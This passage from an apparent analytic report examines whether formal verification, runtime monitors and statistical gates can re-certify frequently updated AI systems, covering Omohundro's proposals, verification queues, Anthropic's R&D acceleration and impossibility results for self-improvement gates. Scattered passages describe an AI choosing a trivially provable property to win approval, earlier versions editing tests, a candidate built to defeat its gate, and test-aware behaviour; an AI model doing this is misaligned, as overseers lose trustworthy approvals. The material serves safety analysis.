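Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover. Its engineers used formal verification to check its Mars landing software, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so flawless software would still leave the other 80%.

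Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted DNA synthesis machines with a proof that they cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. He adds that a proof about a machine's design does not show that a particular machine matches the design, and that the user of an online chatbot cannot check which system is answering.

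A commenter on Dickson's post called the DNA example a straw man, saying the actual proposal was to prove narrower claims, such as that a synthesiser cannot produce certain known pathogens.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds accepts verification as one part of safety work but thinks its advocates claim too much. He regards even a model with a few billion parameters as far beyond what any verifier can handle. He thinks using a world model only replaces this problem with another, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers list the threats directly and examine each one. He also does not think AI-written, formally verified software can replace general AI systems, because he expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks.

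Omohundro agreed with many of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He answered that engineers can design systems whose safety is feasible to prove, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. Bridges last because their builders follow explicit rules based on models with known limits, and a proof checker could confirm that a design follows those rules. He expected AI to make such proofs easy to produce. He also proposed that DNA synthesis machines make only sequences digitally signed by a safety authority, with hardware that erases its keys if anyone tampers with it.

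The signature scheme answers the biological objection fairly well, because a machine can check a signature without simulating a human body, and human experts still decide what is dangerous. The tamper-sensing hardware helps with the worry that a machine may not match its proof, though someone would still have to inspect the hardware. Dickson's complaint that advocates promise a zero failure rate applies more to Tegmark and Omohundro's paper than to the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows probabilities. Omohundro also accepted in his reply that physical failures will happen and that proofs can only limit how likely they are.

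The bridge argument is weaker. Design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A hostile designer could obey every rule and look for a fault that the rules don't cover. Omohundro's own example, Rowhammer, is an attack of this kind. By repeatedly reading some cells of a memory chip, an attacker can flip bits in neighbouring cells, which a proof about the chip's digital logic would not rule out. Better theorem provers alone would not solve this. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proving, and said the main difficulty was in the models and specifications.

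Omohundro offered no formal definition of deception and no way to verify a large network. When another participant asked whether he wanted to prove that an advanced AI would behave safely, he said his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. Under his plan, infrastructure would refuse any AI request that came without a proof that it obeyed the rules. This is closer to runtime assurance than to certifying each version of the AI, because the AI remains untrusted and a trusted checker examines each request.

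### What a monitor has to specify

A monitor needs a specification just as a certificate does, although the specification problem is sometimes raised as an objection to certificates alone. In the braking example, both can use the same formula $C$. The verifier must prove that $C$ holds for the network in every state that satisfies $I$, while a monitor only has to evaluate $C$ for the current state and the command that the network has just proposed. Teuber and colleagues derive their condition with ModelPlex, a method for generating runtime monitors.

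The monitor compares a single gap with a single number, so its work is the same whether the network has 270 ReLUs or 7 billion parameters. Scale is therefore almost no problem for any property that engineers can express in terms of the current state and the proposed action.

The monitor can also use facts that become known only while the system is running. For example, it can easily check the conversation record to see whether the customer has confirmed the booking number before the agent cancels a flight. To certify the agent, a verifier would have to show that it always waits for this confirmation, with every possible customer, including those who try to mislead it. According to Dantas and colleagues, most methods that check agents before execution need a finite workflow defined in advance, whereas runtime checks can handle plans that the agent makes up as it goes along. A monitor that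 can't decide whether to allow an action can refuse it if the system has a safe alternative, which many software agents lack.

Finding the right formula is no easier when the monitor checks one action at a time. $C$ prevents collisions only because the proof about the envelope covers every state in which $I$ holds, and engineers have to complete that proof before the van drives. The monitor's advantage is that this one proof serves for every later network. If the model of the brakes is wrong, the monitor and the certificate both fail.

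Harm that builds up over many steps is difficult for both. An agent could pass on a customer's address, travel dates and alarm code in three separate messages, each harmless by itself. A monitor would need a formula that accounts for what the agent has already sent and might send next, much as $C$ accounts for the van's stopping distance.

Deception may be harder to detect with a monitor than to rule out by proof. A monitor can check a statement against a database, but a misleading statement can be literally true. One useful requirement might be that an agent gives the same answer whether or not the prompt reveals that it is a test. As with leaked secrets, checking this requires comparing two runs, which a proof can do in principle but a monitor cannot. The competition's new format can express properties that apply the same network twice. But according to Teuber and colleagues, recent work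 on properties of the whole input space, outside the control of vehicles and machines, handles networks of about 100 ReLUs.

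## Whether verification can keep pace with new versions

Re-certification fails if the proofs take too long, even if the van's operator has written down every property that matters and a verifier can prove each of them.

### A queue of versions

Let $U$ be the time between updates, $V$ the time one verifier needs for one version, and $c$ the number of verifiers working in parallel, each on a different version. New versions arrive at a rate of $1/U$, and the verifiers finish them at a rate of at most $c/V$. The queue therefore grows whenever

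$$\frac{1}{U} > \frac{c}{V}, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad V > cU.$$

The van gets a new network every 7 days. Suppose verifying each version takes 10 days and the operator has one verifier. Ten versions arrive between day 0 and day 63, but by day 70 the verifier has finished only seven. The delay between a version's arrival and its certificate also grows by three days with each version. It is 28 days for the seventh version and would be 163 days for the 52nd, after a year of updates.

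A second verifier stops the queue from growing, because each verifier then gets a new version every 14 days and needs only 10 to check it. Every version still waits 10 days for its certificate, so a newer network is always ready before the van may use the previous one.

To shorten the wait, the machines have to share the work on one version. This is often possible because the properties can be checked separately, as can the cases into which branch and bound splits them. Singh's 10,000 specifications, at a minute each, would take one machine almost seven days but ten machines about 17 hours. Sharing the work is not enough when the cases for a single property multiply faster than the operator can add machines.

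### Building on a version that may fail

The engineers will probably train version 9 from version 8, version 10 from version 9, and so on, before anyone knows whether version 8 is safe. If there is one verifier and each proof takes 10 days, the result for version 8 comes on day 80. By then versions 9 to 12 exist, and if version 8 fails, the engineers may have to discard all four and start again from version 7.

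A failure in one version does not by itself invalidate the certificate for a later version. A complete proof about the weights of version 9 is valid wherever those weights came from. But later versions often inherit the fault and fail too. If a gate approved version 9 only because its weights were close to those of version 8, the failure of version 8 removes the grounds for that approval.

The problem is worse when the earlier version did more than supply starting weights, for example by writing training code, generating data or editing the tests. If that version later turns out to be unsafe, a certificate that its successor brakes within 10 metres does not cover what it did to the rest of the successor's software. The safest policy for a self-improving system is therefore to certify each version before it works on the next, which makes $V$ a lower limit on the time between generations.

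### What a faster verifier gains

A verifier that is faster by a constant factor gains a fixed amount of time if updates keep accelerating. Assume, purely for illustration, that the update rate doubles every four months. A verifier that is $s$ times faster then keeps up for an additional

$$4\log_2 s \text{ months}.$$

A speedup of $s = 2.4$, IVAN's average on image classifiers, lets verification keep pace for about five months longer. If updates start out weekly, a verifier that needs 5 days falls behind after about two months, and one that is 2.4 times faster falls behind after about seven. Even IVAN's best speedup, a factor of 43, would gain less than two years. Each doubling of the number of machines gains four months and doubles the cost.

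Whether verification keeps pace depends heavily on how quickly updates and verification are assumed to speed up. If updates stay weekly, a verifier that needs five days keeps up indefinitely. A verifier whose speed doubles every four months also keeps up, so it matters a good deal whether AI can accelerate proving as much as it accelerates training.

### Hardness in theory and in practice

Complexity theory gives reason to doubt that verifiers will keep getting faster on every problem. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in a given region that produces a forbidden output. In the worst case, the running time of every known method for NP-complete problems grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this.

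The proof works by building logic puzzles out of ReLUs. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the requirement "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1-c)\big)$$

outputs 0 if the requirement holds and 1 if it doesn't. A network that adds up one such unit for each requirement outputs 0 only when all of them hold together. To prove that its output is always positive, a verifier has to prove that the puzzle has no solution. (Extra units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every logic puzzle of this kind.

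The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size. A network trained to brake a van may be easier to verify, because it isn't designed to encode a logic puzzle. The paper that proved the theorem also introduced Reluplex, a verifier that handled networks ten times larger than earlier tools could. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate quantities that may temporarily be inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes, and splits a ReLU only when necessary. In many cases it never needs to split one, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). Albarghouthi warns of an exponential explosion in the worst case but calls the approach promising in practice.

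The theorem also does not apply to incomplete verifiers, which can be fast on every network. Engineers can also train networks to be easy to verify. For the operator, hardness mainly makes $V$ unpredictable. Even if last week's proof took a day, this week's is not guaranteed to finish within the week.

### How fast frontier models change

The largest AI developers change their systems at several speeds. Every training step produces new weights, but almost all of these versions exist only for moments and never act. Developers use some finished models internally and later release some of those to the public. Only versions that act need a certificate. Developers therefore don't need to certify training steps, unless a model in training can already use real tools, but they do need to certify internal models, which write code and run experiments.

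Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, as R&D World reports. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. These public releases were 21 and 48 days apart, which is slower than the van's weekly schedule, and the two intervals give no sign of a doubling every four months. An outside body that had to certify every developer's models would face a much faster pace. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists new models from five companies in a single week of November.

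Internal versions do not follow the public release schedule. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. Staff who used the most capable one said it made them about twelve times as productive, though METR considered such answers very weak evidence. Certifying these models just before public release would have been too late, because they were already helping to build the next ones.

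How much AI systems help with AI research is disputed. In September, Anthropic published an index in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human only supervises. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the index is based on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records in July, and Claude itself rated how automated they were. Claude ran none of the measured work entirely on its own. The figure therefore comes from the developer and depends on its own product's ratings, but the rise from February is large.

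Even if AI does a high share of the work, progress may not be faster. In an August report, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the private version of the report expressed less certainty and called it plausible that the company had passed that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

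Newer figures supersede the August statement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expects from future models. According to the documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model had not met the threshold.

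The evidence behind the twofold figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. The scores also cover tasks that are easy to grade, which may exaggerate the improvement. And they measure how quickly capabilities rise, whereas the queue depends on how often versions change. A company could double its rate of progress by releasing twice as often or by improving each new model twice as much. Larger improvements at the same release rate would leave $U$ unchanged but make the old proof less useful for the new version.

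METR's investigation lasted 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. During that time Anthropic released at least two sets of models and finished training at least one more internal one. METR was measuring the pace of research rather than approving a version, so the 78 days aren't a measurement of $V$. They suggest, though, that a thorough outside review can take longer than the interval between versions, even when nobody attempts a proof. For a mathematical certificate that such a model does no serious harm, $V$ can't yet be given a value, because no method exists to produce one.

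### Certifying fewer versions, or waiting

The simplest remedy is to skip versions. Suppose that each time the van's single verifier finishes, it takes the newest network and drops any older ones still waiting. In 70 days it still issues seven certificates, for versions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, but the queue no longer grows, and no certified version waits more than 16 days. The operator loses three intermediate networks, which a newer one would soon have replaced anyway.

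Skipping versions works less well when the verifier reuses earlier proofs. If the operator certifies every fourth weekly version, the verifier has four weeks for each proof, but the weights have changed more since the last certified version, so the old proof is less useful. The verifier would spend some of the extra time on work that weekly proofs avoid.

An operator can also hold each update until its proof is done. The operator loses more by waiting when the last certified version is much worse than the update. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much waiting would delay progress in frontier AI, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. They assumed that developers wait before letting a new model do AI research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far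 more capable than humans, by 126 days. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic adopted in November, delayed it by 37 days.

The delay is small because researchers keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock present this as a shortcoming. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock find that the waits he proposes would gain much less time. The result is rather encouraging for re-certification, because a developer could spend 60 days checking each new model without falling years behind. But the estimate comes from a speculative model of the future, and a developer whose rivals didn't wait could still lose its lead.

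Waiting also becomes harder to sustain as models do more of the work. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez describes a loop in which each more powerful model brings the next one sooner, leaving less time to verify the new model before it starts work. A fixed waiting period breaks this loop if the developer observes it. If verification takes longer than the period allows, the developer has to extend the wait or let an unverified model start work.

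### Letting AI write the proofs

If AI accelerates research, it might accelerate proving too. As with proof-carrying code, the operator can use a proof written by an AI without trusting that AI, because checking a proof is a separate task from finding one. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An invented lemma or a gap in the argument makes the check fail, whether it was a mistake or an attempt to deceive. People need to trust only the kernel, the statement of the property and the description of the system in the proof.

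The same division works for branch and bound. In the IVAN example, an untrusted AI could directly propose the pruned tree with three cases. A trusted checker would then confirm that the three cases cover every input and that the lower bound in each is at least zero. A bad proposal would waste time but could not produce a false certificate.

Language models have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs about ordinary software. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked them for programs with proofs of correctness. Models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On a separate set of Dafny verification tasks, the best rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The Lean figure is the most relevant here, because people have to trust a large automated solver to accept a Dafny proof but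 only a small kernel to accept a Lean one. Models have improved since, so these rates are probably too low for late 2026.

Proof writing may be especially suited to rapid progress by AI. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, and a proof checker grades every attempt automatically.

Neural networks are less promising candidates for short proofs than ordinary programs are. A programmer can usually explain why the code works, and a proof can follow that explanation. A trained network has millions of numbers and no such explanation, so a proof may have to go through a long list of cases. The hardness result also implies that some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof in any system with an efficient checker, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. No AI, however capable, could find a short proof of those properties,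 so the checker would have to work through a long one.

People remain part of the process as well. Suppose that 8 of the 10 days of verification are machine time and the other 2 go to engineers who confirm that the properties and the operating domain still fit the new version. A prover that is 2.4 times faster reduces the total to

$$\frac{8}{2.4} + 2 \approx 5.3 \text{ days},$$

which is enough for weekly updates. An infinitely fast prover would reduce it to 2 days and no further. If the update rate doubled every four months, one team of engineers would fall behind after about seven months even with instant proofs. More teams could share the queue, but each version would still wait 2 days.

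The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Human review also limits runtime monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitors examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000 before execution. A later check flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people reviewed about 50. The monitors could run without a proof about each new model, but other software had to handle nearly all the flagged cases.

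If an AI also took over the engineers' two days of work writing the property, the kernel would no longer provide protection, because a kernel, like any verifier, cannot check whether the property is the right one. An AI whose goal is to get its update approved could choose a property that is easy to prove, such as "the van brakes when an obstacle is within 10 metres and the speed is zero". That property covers only a van that has already stopped, but the kernel would still accept the proof.

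## How the risk of a wrong approval grows over many versions

A gate can wrongly approve a version for several reasons, one of which is that the property it checks is too weak to matter. The chance of a wrong approval may be small for each version, but the chance of at least one grows with the number of versions. Suppose each approval has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 approvals are all right is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 63%. With weekly updates, the van would reach its thousandth version after 19 years, while a system that changed every hour would reach it in six weeks.

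Approvals are rarely independent, because every version has to pass the same test suite. For example, there might be a 1% chance that the suite has no test for icy roads, in which case 10% of approvals would be wrong. Each approval still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the chance of at least one wrong approval in 1,000 is only about 1%. If the test is missing, though, about 100 of the 1,000 approved versions are unsafe. The average is one wrong approval per thousand, the same as when approvals are independent.

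These figures also assume a constant error rate. A system that learns from past acceptances and rejections may get better at finding gaps in the tests, which would raise the chance of a wrong approval with each version.

A monitor's risk grows with hours of operation rather than with the number of versions. Suppose the van's monitor fails at a dangerous moment once in 100,000 hours of driving, on average, and the van drives 2,000 hours a year. Over 19 years, the chance of at least one failure is about 32%. If the network changed after every hour of driving, the monitor's risk over 1,000 versions would be about 1%, while the gate's would still be 63%. New versions still affect the monitor's risk indirectly, since a network that gets into danger twice as often gives the monitor twice as many chances to fail.

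An operator can limit a gate's total risk by making it stricter as the series goes on. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, suggest a schedule in which the permitted chance of error at test $k$ is $0.05/(k(k+1))$. These chances (2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on) add up to 5% over an endless series, so the chance of any error is at most 5%, even if the errors are correlated. However, a stricter gate rejects more good versions.

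### How strictness starves a gate

Scrivens, who proposed the Lipschitz ball as a way round this problem, states the conflict as two conditions. Let $f_n$ be the false acceptance rate at step $n$, the share of unsafe versions that the gate lets through, and let $a_n$ be the share of safe versions that it accepts. A self-improving system should satisfy

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} f_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} a_n = \infty.$$

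The condition on $f_n$ keeps the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite however long the series runs, and the condition on $a_n$ means the system never stops accepting safe updates.

A statistical gate looks at some features of a proposal, such as its weights or its test scores, and accepts the proposal if they fall within a certain region. If safe and unsafe proposals overlap in these features, a region that contains very few unsafe proposals can't contain many safe ones. Scrivens expresses this with Hölder's inequality, a standard mathematical result:

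$$a_n \le C f_n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < 1.$$

The constants $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how much safe and unsafe proposals overlap. Suppose the gate uses a single, normally distributed score, and safe proposals score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. Then $C \approx 2.72$ and $\beta = 2/3$ are valid choices. With these values, cutting the false acceptance rate by a factor of 1,000 cuts the limit on $a_n$ by a factor of 100. If $f_n$ falls as $1/n^2$, the limits on $a_n$ add up to less than 10, so the gate would accept fewer than ten safe updates on average, however long it ran.

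Scrivens's theorem generalises this example. If $f_n$ is at most $c/n^p$ for some constant $c$ and some $p > 1$, and the overlap is large enough, then the sum of the $a_n$ is also finite, so no statistical gate of this kind can meet both conditions.

A finite series has a limit as well. For $N$ versions and a total risk budget $B$, the best possible gate accepts at most

$$N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\big)$$

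safe updates on average. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average scores of safe and unsafe proposals, in standard deviations. Take a million versions, a budget of 1 and $\Delta = 1$. Each version may have a false acceptance rate of one in a million, which puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. That is 3.75 above the average safe score, and only 0.0087% of safe proposals reach it. The gate would therefore accept about 87 updates even if all million proposals were safe.

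The corresponding figure for a verifier is 500,000, assuming it accepts half of all proposals. Scrivens's ball reached that rate on the 240-parameter robot controller only with updates about 30 times smaller than those he gave the statistical gates. At the gates' update size, it would accept fewer than one proposal in a million.

The figure of 87 also depends heavily on how much evidence the gate has. If 25 independent tests each separate safe from unsafe proposals by one standard deviation, their average separates the two groups by five of its own standard deviations, and the same formula gives about 600,000 accepted updates. Real tests are seldom independent, since 25 runs of one simulator can all miss the same problems. Better testing can still raise the limit greatly, though it can't remove it for an endless series of updates.

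The theorem also doesn't cover false acceptance rates that shrink more slowly than every such power law but still have a finite sum, such as $1/(n(\ln n)^2)$. With normally distributed scores, a gate on that schedule would meet both conditions, although its accepted updates would accumulate very slowly. Scrivens also excludes cases where the features separate safe from unsafe proposals perfectly, where weights can take only discrete values, or where engineers restrict updates in advance so that the overlap disappears. He accepts that a statistical gate may be good enough for a short deployment with a generous budget.

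### Eighteen classifiers and a shield

Scrivens tested eighteen statistical gates on random changes to the robot controller's weights. Fifteen combined standard types of classifier with different descriptions of the weights, each trained on 1,000 labelled examples. The other three were a small neural network trained once, the same network retrained every 50 steps, and a hybrid that used a control barrier function, a formula for the boundary of the safe region.

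All eighteen failed the two conditions. The network trained once accepted 37% of unsafe controllers and 42% of safe ones. The retrained network rejected everything after step 42. The hybrid accepted 9% of unsafe controllers and 5% of safe ones. One deep network classified all its training examples correctly, but its false acceptance rates on new proposals added up to at least 52.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Any gate with a fixed false acceptance rate above zero fails the condition on total risk, so most of the failures follow from arithmetic. In a separate test with artificial data, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe proposals and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and failed for this reason too. The classifiers also had very little information for telling safe controllers from unsafe ones, whose features differed by only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations on three standard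 simulated robots. They judged a controller by its weights without running it, whereas an operator who tests a new version watches how it behaves.

A comparison with three gates based on safe reinforcement learning is closer to ordinary testing, because these gates ran the controller in simulation. One used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which improves a controller subject to a limit on violations. Another used a Lyapunov-style check. The third was a shield, which here rejected any controller that broke a constraint rather than overriding single actions. The table shows how many of 200 proposals each gate accepted in short and full simulations.

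| Gate | Short: unsafe accepted | Short: safe accepted | Full: unsafe accepted | Full: safe accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO-style | 17 | 49 | 0 | 37 |
| Lyapunov-style | 34 | 108 | 52 | 37 |
| Shield | 54 | 146 | 0 | 78 |
| Lipschitz ball, same update size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With short simulations, the shield accepted all 200 proposals. With full simulation, it made no false acceptances and accepted 78 safe controllers, while the ball accepted none. Scrivens explains that the CPO-style gate and the shield succeeded because they in effect ran the test that defined safety in the experiment. He objects to the computation required, but at 410 milliseconds each, a million full simulations would take one machine less than five days. A realistic simulation of a van would take much longer and would only approximate safety on the road.

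Errors can also accumulate over a chain of balls. If each new ball's sensitivity estimate has a 0.1% chance of being too low, a chain of 1,000 balls has a 63% chance of including at least one estimate that is too low, the same figure as in the opening calculation.

Anyone can check the inequality, but these experiments, like the rest of Scrivens's March 2026 preprint, still await independent replication.

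### Paying with more evidence

Scrivens's theorem would apply to Wu and colleagues' schedule if every version came with the same amount of evidence. Their method can avoid this by collecting more evidence as the tests get stricter. It compares each candidate with the current version on fresh examples and adopts the candidate only if the improvement is statistically significant at the level allowed for that test.

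For a true improvement of $\mu$, a permitted error of $\alpha_k$ and a chance $\beta$ of missing the improvement (no relation to the earlier exponent), a simple version of the test needs at most about

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

comparisons. To detect an improvement of one percentage point nine times out of ten, that comes to about 236,000 comparisons for the first test, 631,000 for the thousandth and 995,000 for the millionth. The evidence required grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error.

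Wu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Scrivens if the strength of the evidence has a fixed limit. Suppose no test result can be more than 1,000 times as likely for a good update as for a bad one. Then the chance of accepting a good update is at most 1,000 times the permitted error. The permitted errors add up to 5%, so the gate accepts at most 50 updates on average, however many are proposed.

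In one of their experiments, a program chose settings for a numerical solver over 40 rounds. A gate that adopted anything that looked better on eight examples made at least one bad choice in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The strict gate made no bad choices but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% error in every test also made none, with fewer comparisons than the strict gate, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer the shrinking schedule.

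In simulations with artificial data, the strict gate made errors in 0.15–0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35–3.95% for the simpler gate. Nearly all the errors it avoided were approvals of updates that had no effect, and its final performance was lower than the simpler gate's in all four settings. With the evidence capped at 512 observations, the chance of accepting a small real improvement fell from 29% at a 5% error level to 5% at the error level allowed for the tenth test.

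Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far an agent can reliably improve its own prompts, code and tools.

Even a correct statistical guarantee covers only the measured average. Wu and colleagues note that it doesn't limit catastrophic losses in rare cases. The van's average driving score could improve every week while its behaviour on ice got worse. The guarantee also holds only if the system cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the error budget it has used.

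### A candidate that defeats its gate

More evidence doesn't help against the problem in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, an October 2026 preprint whose argument involves no statistics. It supposes that the current agent scores 0 and that a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input. Someone then proposes a program that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
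3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, it scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can contain its own description in this way. So no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

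The paper acknowledges that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The paper adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. It also proves that even an easier task is impossible, because no procedure can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one. The preprint comes with machine-checked Lean proofs of its main theorems.

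The theorem also applies to a gate that flips coins, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of coin flips and calculate how likely the gate is to accept. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a human.

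The guarantee holds again if the gate runs each candidate for at most $T$ steps and considers a fixed, finite list of proposals, because it can then try them all. A candidate that ran this gate inside itself would take longer than $T$ steps and score 0. The gate is sound and finds an improvement whenever the list contains one, but only for performance measured within $T$ steps.

In a related preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. Here too, the impossibility lies in meeting all the demands at once.

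Readers have over-interpreted such results before. Alfonseca and colleagues argued from computability theory that it is impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, an existential-risk research centre in Cambridge, objects to popular summaries that took this to mean that complex AI systems cannot be designed without unintended consequences. It points out that if those summaries were right, work on formal verification would hardly be worth funding.

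### Better scores from a worse system

A gate with a time limit can approve a series of updates that each make the system worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves this with a simple chain of programs. With ten tasks and a time limit for each, the original version solves all ten, but too slowly, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The next version solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all. Its measured score rises to 1, while its true score falls to 9. After five such updates, the system solves five tasks quickly and can't solve the other five.

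The gate's decisions are correct for the measured score in every round, and nobody is trying to cheat. Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The van's operator could run short tests every week and much longer ones every few months, although the van might drive with a worse network between the long tests.

Performance can also decline if each version is compared only with the one before it. If a gate accepts any version that is at most half a point worse than its predecessor, twenty updates can lower performance by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original as well would prevent this. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon with an early study of this gradual decline, known as bio-creep, in medical prediction models.

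*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that when agents revise their own tools and memory, updates chosen for measured performance can overfit or make the system forget. Updates that are harmless on their own may also be dangerous in combination. One update might let an agent remember customers' passport numbers, and a later one might attach its memory to error reports. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) therefore argues that safety analysis should track the lasting changes each accepted update makes, because treating an update as a single unit hides them.

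### What a gate can still promise

These results still allow a sound gate that rejects many good updates. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. A gate that requires a checked proof is more practical. It never accepts a false improvement, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that it must miss infinitely many real ones under the paper's unbounded score.

A certificate can still be false for the real van if the checker has a bug or the figure for the braking force is wrong. But every version shares these errors, so they are more like the missing test for icy roads than 1,000 independent chances of a wrong approval. The risk accumulates if engineers write a new property or model for every version.

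Tests offer weaker protection. If the error rate stays constant, the chance of at least one wrong approval rises with every version. If the error rate shrinks with each version, the operator has to collect more and more evidence or accept fewer updates. These problems may be manageable over a few dozen versions, but over thousands they are a strong argument against relying on test-based re-certification alone.

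### Whether a monitor escapes

The van's monitor checks one command at a time, not a whole network. A network could contain a copy of the monitor and predict its verdict, but the self-referential trick would still fail, because the command is fixed by the time the monitor checks it, and its effect on the van depends on the engine and the brakes.

A monitor has much the same drawback as a sound gate, except that it rejects safe commands instead of safe versions. It also requires a fallback and an accurate model of the vehicle, and it can enforce only safety properties in Schneider's sense. A monitor would not prevent the decline in the ten-task example. It could keep the van from hitting anything while each new network drove worse than the last and triggered the fallback more often.

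Monitors for software agents often have no such model to calculate from. If the monitor is a trained classifier, Scrivens's inequality applies to it too, with actions in place of versions, and there are far more actions than versions. Anthropic's monitors examined about a billion decisions in August. If one in a million of those had been dangerous, and the monitors had missed 1% of the dangerous ones, about ten dangerous actions would have got through, even if the AI model had never changed.

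## How regulators and AI developers re-approve changed systems

Regulators and AI developers already have to decide how to handle learned components that change after approval. They can approve a single version, a range of planned changes, or a safety layer that stays the same while the component changes. They rely mostly on test evidence rather than certificates, so errors that build up over a long series of test-based approvals could affect most of them.

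### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before selling the changed version. Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer can make a change without a new application if the change follows a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already approved. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

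In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency explains what a plan for an AI-based device should contain. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA (2025) has since reissued it. A plan has three parts:

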